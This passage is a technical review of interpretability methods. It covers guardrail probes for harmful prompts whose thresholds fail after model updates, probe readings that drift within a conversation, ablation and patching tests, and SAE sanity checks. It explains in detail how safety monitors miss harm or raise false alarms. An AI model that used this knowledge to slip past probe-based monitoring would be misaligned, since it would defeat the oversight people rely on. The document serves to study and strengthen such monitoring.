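Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found failures in both directions. They fitted probes for harmful prompts to public models, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later version of the model. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates:

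| Update | Change in false alarms | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version | From 1.01% to 15.12% | From 40% to 79% | From 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell by about 95% | From 74% to 37% | From 0.978 to 0.973 |
| All 18 tests | At least doubled in ten, at least halved in one | | Never changed by more than 0.006 |

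Duan's AUC-based criteria would not have identified any of these probes as stale. Measures of overall similarity can also miss the problem. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the false-alarm rate roughly tripled even though CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer.

The results don't show which kinds of update are most dangerous. Eight of the ten large increases came from a first group of nine tests, most of which compared a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) with its instruction-tuned version. In that group, Shire and Kim prompted the instruction-tuned models without the chat formatting these models were trained on, which may have contributed to the shift.

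They were better able to explain the change in false alarms. In the second group, they took the benign scores from before each update and adjusted only their mean and spread to match those of the benign scores afterwards. This reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Adjusting the mean alone did so in 46.

The simplest repair is therefore to run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. This brought false alarms to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine tests of the first group. It doesn't necessarily restore detection: for the first Mistral update, the probe flagged 35 per cent of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 40 per cent before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble those the deployed model receives.

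Mapping the new activations back to the old ones, as Duan did, does not reliably correct the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the map in 27 cases. The false-alarm rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when they used ridge regression, and in 13 when they restricted the map to rotations and reflections. AUC stayed high with both maps.

The fine-tuning data can matter more than the amount of fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on different datasets for up to 400 steps. After 25 steps on examples of safe and unsafe answers, the probe's false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. The safety training seems to have moved benign prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm. More steps did not make the damage worse. They ran each kind of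 training only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### What fine-tuning does to the features

The largest changes may come when a base model first learns to follow instructions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well four public versions of OLMo-2-7B recalled information from their context. Probe accuracy for this information rose from 0.79 to 0.95 at the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then levelled off. Shire and Kim also found the largest change in OLMo 2 at the first stage. False alarms rose almost sixfold at that stage and by about 6 per cent or less at each later one, although the first stage also introduced the chat format.

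A model's use of information can change separately from a probe's ability to read it. In another OLMo model, recall fell from 59 to 51 per cent over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend.

Fine-tuning can also change which inputs activate a direction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7 to 8 per cent worse, and most of that loss came from the change to conversational text. Reconstruction was good even for tokens on which the two models' activations differed substantially, but the features active in both models made up only 10 to 50 per cent of those active in either.

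Refusal in Gemma-2-2B shows how feature labels can mislead a researcher after fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues found the 64 SAE features in each of the base and chat models that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Only five features were in both sets. The researchers then combined each set to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Adding the approximation built from the chat model's features made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, while adding the one built from the base model's features had almost no effect. The chat model had apparently started using existing directions for a new purpose, so labels based on the base model's behaviour could be wrong for it.

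The overlap of five features may exaggerate the change. The base model has no chat format, so the researchers read its activations at a line break and the chat model's at the end of the chat template. A large SAE can also have several features with similar meanings, and a small shift in the activations might replace one with another. The intervention is stronger evidence because it compares the effects of the two sets of features in the same model.

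*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also found that a refusal direction taken from a base model had limited effect in the post-trained version. This need not conflict with the stability of Duan's refusal-compliance probes, because Duan started from models that had already learned to refuse, and the probes distinguished safe from unsafe requests, which a model can do without refusing.

Fine-tuning can also leave a direction readable while changing how strongly inputs activate it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separated tweets by Republican and Democratic members of the US Congress with an AUC of 0.935. Tam gave this model and its base model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". Scores along the direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model.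 The base model often completed the political sentences with one-sided advocacy, while the Instruct model summarised several views.

Tam concludes that preference training compressed the partisan signal without removing it. The probe's success on the Instruct model is good evidence that the signal remains. The evidence for compression is weaker because Tam fitted the probe to the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. The comparison also covers all of the training between the two versions, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

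The scores are hard to interpret even in the Instruct model. They averaged 0.17, on the Republican side, although the model's answers were balanced. Tam attributes about two-thirds of that average to a constant inherited from the tweets, and much of the rest to a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which appeared mostly in Republican tweets. The sign of the score is therefore not a reliable measure of the model's political leaning.

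Tam also argues that training cut the link between this partisan structure and the model's output. Adding directions for partisan policy content changed the base model's text but left the Instruct model's text balanced. But Tam had earlier found that amplifying the whole partisan direction changed the positions the Instruct model took, so training cannot have cut the link entirely.

### Traces on unrelated text

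Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can make a feature active on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts.

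These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated them into words, the baking model's average difference produced "culinary", and the financial model's produced "stocks" and "investments". Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text similar to its training data. A language model given this evidence and allowed five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. Without the evidence, it succeeded in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

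Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. The subject never varies in training, like the input x₃ in the three-input network, so the fine-tuning loss does not penalise a baking feature that stays active when the text is about something else.

They tested this explanation by replacing the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with its value in the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models, so the bias had helped them fit that data. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in two models, as expected if the bias came from overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, the loss rose slightly, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

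Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even with only one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts, a language model could no longer reliably identify the subject from the evidence. Mixing also made the models learn the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training to follow instructions left little or no trace, so these results probably apply more to specialised models than to ordinary chat models. A constant shift of this kind could still move all of a frozen probe's scores, making its threshold wrong without changing how it ranks examples.

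None of these studies included probe readings in the fine-tuning signal. Once a probe's reading is included, training constrains the feature. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) included them, and newly fitted probes could still decode the target property after training.

### Changes within a conversation

A reading can also change while the weights stay fixed. A model's activations depend on everything said so far, so a direction's meaning may change during a conversation.

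Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a probe for factuality using yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question they supplied both answers in turn and read the activations at "Yes" or "No". If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is the sum over all questions of

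φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)

A positive margin means that the probe scores correct answers higher overall, and a negative one means that it scores incorrect answers higher.

In the first experiment, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the model's next two answers were wrong. The margin then became negative, even for basic science questions. The probe may have learned to detect which answer the model was expected to give. In ordinary prompts this is usually the true answer, so the original training data could not distinguish the two. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day conversations to the probe's training data so that it had to identify true answers in both settings.

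The improved probe still failed in other conversations. The researchers replayed one in which a model discussed its own consciousness, and another in which a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 95 per cent in both conversations, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 per cent to zero.

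Lampinen and colleagues think the model was probably playing a role, although the conversation could instead have changed what it took to be true. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, perhaps because they were clearly fiction and did not require the model to adopt a character's views. At the end of the chakra conversation, a user asked the model to review its answers. The model criticised them, and the readings moved part of the way back.

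Next-token training gives some reason to expect this, because a model needs to represent what a speaker would assert, true or not, to predict what the speaker will say. A feature that tracks what the speaker would assert would look like a factuality feature as long as the speaker was accurate. The opposite-day examples ruled out one alternative to factuality but could not rule out every other property that usually accompanies a true answer.

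The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter model, possibly because the smallest model makes less use of long contexts. The opposite-day result also held in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the later questions too poorly for the researchers to test the other conversations. They used only a few conversations. Some questions about a model's consciousness also have no agreed answer, though the chakra conversation avoids most of that difficulty.

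Because the probe read activations after the answer had appeared, these experiments do not show that the feature influenced the answer. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer that made the model more likely to say "Yes" when they added it in an empty context. Adding the same direction made "Yes" less likely after the chakra conversation but had roughly its original effect after the consciousness conversation. An intervention that works in one long conversation therefore may not work in another.

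## Testing whether the model uses a feature that can be decoded

A successful probe does not show that training shaped the feature it reads, or that the model uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they kept only training examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' starting word vectors, which came from earlier training on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected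 from guessing.

Tense never varied in that training data, like x₃ in the three-input network. The researchers also tested a property that varied but was irrelevant to the task, like x₂. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance. They were less accurate on smaller networks, so spare capacity may help networks retain irrelevant information.

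A probe can also succeed by detecting something related to the property instead of the property itself. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may only be detecting the word. They reverse the probe by predicting the activations from a list of known properties, then leave out one property and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If leaving out grammatical category makes no difference while word identity is on the list, the category explains nothing about the activations that the other properties don't already explain. In their speech and text models, syntax and word identity each contributed separately to the prediction. This method measures what the activations contain better than probe accuracy does, but it still does not test what the model does with that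 information.

### Control tasks with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses random labels, as Concept Energy does, to check whether a probe is only memorising words. In the control task, "dog" might always be labelled 12 and "run" always 31. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

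They tried this with 45 part-of-speech tags and ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

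High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's success, but low selectivity is harder to interpret. Activations usually identify the current word, so a high score on a control task can come from the activations as well as from the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* tested a new kind of probe that scored 74 per cent on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is also unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random label.

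Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. For the control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

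A control task changes the probe's labels but not the model, so even a highly selective probe may decode a feature that the model doesn't use.

### Removing what the probe reads

To test for use, researchers can remove the feature and let the model continue. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest removal replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (h·w)w

The researcher then measures how much the model's output or accuracy changes.

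In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used a more thorough version on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They fitted a probe, removed the directions it used, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label. Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal.

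| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties the researchers tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance.

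The null result for phrase boundaries does not rule out that BERT uses them, because Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before BERT predicted the word, and earlier layers may already have used it. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions.

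Many studies remove only one direction, which can mislead whether or not the model then fails. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of activations that store a value y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, removing its direction leaves (0, y). A model that reads the first copy will then fail even though the activations still contain y, while one that reads the second copy will be unaffected even though it depends on y.

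Jiang found both patterns in small models. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by almost a third, but a newly fitted probe still read the depth perfectly. In a pretrained Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, removing one direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02 per cent. Removing directions until no linear probe worked eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy.

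If removing a property does not change the model's performance, this is evidence that the model does not use the property only if a new probe also fails to find it after the removal. Even then, the property may survive in a nonlinear form. If the removal does more damage than removing random directions, the model depends on something in the removed directions, but that may be a correlated property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the removed labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered almost completely for detailed parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, which showed that removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

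### Brackets that the model has to match

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings such as ([{}]), a task in which the relevant variables are known exactly. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The researchers also looked for depth, the number of brackets currently open, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure.

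In the main model, a probe identified the top-of-stack bracket perfectly, while readings of depth and distance correlated with the true values at 0.67 and 0.35. Removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions had no effect either, whereas removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 points.

To test whether the model uses the top of the stack, the researchers blocked attention from each closing position to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position. In simple sentences where a verb had to agree with its subject, blocking attention from the verb to the subject also reduced accuracy, to chance in three of four networks.

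Sharma and colleagues conclude that the transformers use the top of the stack but not depth or distance. Their claim about the top of the stack is well supported, but the claim about depth and distance is less certain because they tested it differently. They blocked attention to test the top of the stack, but removed directions from the residual stream to test depth and distance. Even for the top of the stack, removing its direction from the residual stream had a much smaller effect than blocking attention.

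They also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors a transformer compares to determine where it attends. Attention to the matching bracket then fell from nearly 1 by between 0.78 and 0.89. The geometry the probes detect therefore seems to help direct attention, even though removing it from the residual stream barely affected the answers.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

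A probe direction can combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and used a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

They used an SAE to break the activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and the probe has direction w, the probe's reading is approximately

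w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

One ranking ordered the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how strongly each feature can change the probe's output. Another used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to fᵢ. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared features did.

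The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used to choose the features, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The whole probe direction also had a considerable effect on the answers, despite the paper's title:

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by both alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% |
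| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe had therefore found a direction that the model uses. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features produced the effect, because they don't reflect how active each feature is. The experiment covered only one layer of one model.

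Adding a probe's direction can also fail to change an answer when the model needs the information. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models at eight points in training. Probes read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest point, step 1,000. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, adding the probe's direction had no clear effect compared with adding random directions. Meanwhile, the AUC of the largest model's own answer scores for predicting the correct label rose from 0.52 to 0.91. That model presumably learned to use the information through other directions.

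### Patching values between inputs

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source input and a target input, copies some of the source's activations into the target run, and lets that run continue. If the answer moves towards the source's answer, the copied activations contain something that differs between the inputs and affects the output. If the answer does not move, later layers may ignore those activations, or another copy of the information may outweigh them, as the rhyme word itself did in Llama-3.1-70B.

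Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a vision transformer that counted up to ten black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into tiles and gives each tile a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image and is used to make the final prediction.

Suppose one image contains shapes A and B and another contains only A. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and copying it in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. Probes could decode the count only weakly from shape tokens in these layers. In the final layers, they decoded it with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer.

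Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the shape tokens into CLS, which would override an early patch, and that this transfer is complete by the final layers, so the shape tokens no longer affect the answer.

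The middle-layer result shows that low probe accuracy is not evidence that a token is unimportant. But because patching replaced everything in the token, we can't conclude that the weakly decodable count itself caused the change. Further tests suggest that the tokens carry only a rough signal about the count. Copying one shape's token from a three-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer to 2, never to 3.

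The shape tokens in the final layer are a clear case of a feature that training does not constrain, because the model predicts from the CLS token and nothing later uses the shape tokens. Circuit sharing may explain why they still encode the count accurately, but Huang and Chang did not test that explanation.

### Activations that the model never produces

Interventions show how a model normally computes only if the altered activations resemble ones it normally has. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods often produce activations outside the natural range. They call this divergence harmless when it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs don't activate.

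They give an example with a small network that answers A when the sum of three ReLU units is positive, and B otherwise. One unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A produce activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. To change the network's answer from B to A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units output 0, so this unit alone changes the answer to A. No natural input activates it, so the network never uses it to recognise class A.

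The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions that researchers can swap between inputs to change one variable. Ordinary DAS trains these directions only to produce the expected output. The remedy adds a penalty for unnatural activations:

L = L_DAS + ε[½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)]

Here ĥ is the activation after the swap, h* is the average of natural activations that have the values the swap should produce, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful.

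The penalty discourages every kind of divergence and cannot identify the pernicious kind. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can identify it. They planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which interventions relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activations was worse than chance at identifying these interventions (AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46). Their activations tended to be closer to natural ones than those of other interventions.

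This weakens the common defence that an intervention is sound because it changes activations no more than natural variation does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes this argument for its own interventions, and the software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie far from the natural distribution. Such checks can reveal large disruptions, but an intervention can pass them and still work through a hidden pathway.

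Liu and Chen's alternative restricts each unit in the layers after the intervention to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This identified the planted pathways well, with AUCs of at least 0.82, when those pathways pushed individual units out of range. It was unreliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

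The results were more reassuring in the original models, which had no planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. The exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range units. The objection therefore seems most serious for interventions trained to produce a chosen answer. However, the test could have missed pathways whose units all stayed in range.

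### What causal use establishes

If changing a feature changes the output on inputs like those in training, the loss can depend on the feature, and training will tend to correct errors that raise the loss. An intervention is more direct evidence that the model uses a feature than a high Concept Energy is. But it doesn't show how the feature arose, because its result, like Q(w), describes only the finished model.

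Nor does causal use show that the feature is accurate. Suppose the version of the three-input network that outputs h₁ − h₂ also responds to x₃ in both hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃

h₂ = x₂ + 2x₃

The output is still x₁, and altering h₂ still changes the output. But h₂ matches x₂ only when x₃ is 0, as it is in training. On other inputs, a researcher who reads x₂ from h₂ gets the wrong value. Even training on those inputs would not correct h₂, because h₁ contains the same error.

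The loss also enforces only the distinctions that the output needs. Grant and colleagues describe a feature that affects later layers only through its sign. Training could keep the sign correct while the feature's size drifted, so a researcher could trust it to separate positive from negative cases but not to measure degree. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features influenced which answer the model gave, but the result does not show that they track whether a statement is true.

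Conversely, a feature can be accurate even when the model fails to use it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models a text that assigned "apple" to one label and "banana" to another, with filler text in between, then asked for the first value. Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong value. When it did so on trials with 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance.

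The model probably encodes the value because retrieving information from earlier text helps with many predictions in training, so the encoding may be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

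## Structure that comes from the untrained network or the reading tool

A feature can look meaningful even if training didn't produce it. For example, probes decoded colour and shape from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained image networks. So before attributing an interpretable feature to training, a researcher needs to know whether the same tool would find an equally good one in an untrained network.

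### What random weights pass on

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a simple reason why it might. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few features out of many, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer with random weights W turns this into

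Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active, with the same strengths. Only their directions have changed, from the columns of D to the columns of WD, so an SAE may still find them.

In a language model, these features can simply be words. An untrained transformer gives each token a random embedding but reuses it every time the token appears, so an SAE can assign a direction to the embedding of "rabbit". The label "the word rabbit" will then correctly predict when that direction is active, but it describes the text and isn't evidence of what the model has learned.

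Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of them. One version had the weights the model had before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept the trained embeddings or randomized them too. As a control, they gave the trained model new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never produced the same vector twice.

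A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, based on texts that activated the feature. It had to use the label to judge whether tokens marked in new texts were the ones that activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The smallest random models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, so the scores seem to become less able to distinguish trained models from random ones as model size grows.

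Another measure did separate trained from random models. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy of the feature is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds only to "rabbit" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control had high entropy too.

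Random layers may also create some of the structure that SAEs find. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a random two-layer network, an SAE could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as the outputs from sparse inputs. They leave open how much this contributes to the results for language models.

The problem may be less serious outside language. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A chess concept such as a fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so there is no single token for it that random weights could pass along.

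### Autoencoders with random parts

The SAE can also contribute structure. It has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores their directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the SAE at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, these partly random SAEs should score much worse than fully trained SAEs.

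Some random baselines did almost as well as fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe used a single feature to detect a concept. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on an editing test, where swapping features should change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language.

The closest matches came from the mildest restriction, which let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This leaves substantial room for learning, because a unit-length direction can meet the limit and still have a learned component of length 0.6. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

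Completely fixed directions are a better test of how well random directions can perform, and they did worse on some measures. In one type of SAE, they explained 58 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent after full training. Their editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.62. But in one comparison they matched the fully trained SAE's score of 0.70 on recognising concepts, so a high score on that test is little evidence that the directions were learned.

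Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each example combined about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct total number of features and the correct average number active per example. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

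When all features were equally common, TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another type of SAE recovered 3 of 3,200 but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. With so many directions in so few dimensions, quite different sets of directions can add up to similar activations, and the SAE training objective does not reward finding the set that generated the data.

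### Another seed and new examples

With a real model, researchers can at least check whether a second SAE finds the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs so that the average similarity within pairs was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched features by encoder or by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

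Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its absence from another SAE is evidence against treating either SAE's list as the model's own set of features. It doesn't show that the feature is spurious, since the second SAE may divide the same information differently.

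Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that such an inventory exists either. Older SAEs that use ReLU units and a penalty on total activation shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, but they might agree because the penalty pushes them towards the same solution. Researchers also need to check that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google used a single seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, which may explain why another study found so many matches between features in neighbouring layers.

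Feature labels come from texts that activate the feature, so the usual interpretability scores also don't show whether the feature misses similar texts. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 activating texts for each feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

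Most features in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features were fairly sensitive, meaning that they often responded to new texts written to resemble their real examples. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to be the reason, because people judged 79 per cent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of further real examples.

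One cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which, for example, a mathematics feature stays inactive on an algebra problem because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider. They had to exclude most features of the largest SAEs, including the rarest, so the results may not apply to the excluded features. If a "harmful request" feature has low sensitivity, a researcher who sees that it is inactive has only weak evidence that the request is harmless.

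### Why linear readings work at all

Probes and SAEs both assume that features lie along directions. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer's architecture requires this of some features, whatever the training method. A transformer computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of the final activations, and attention moves information between positions through linear maps.

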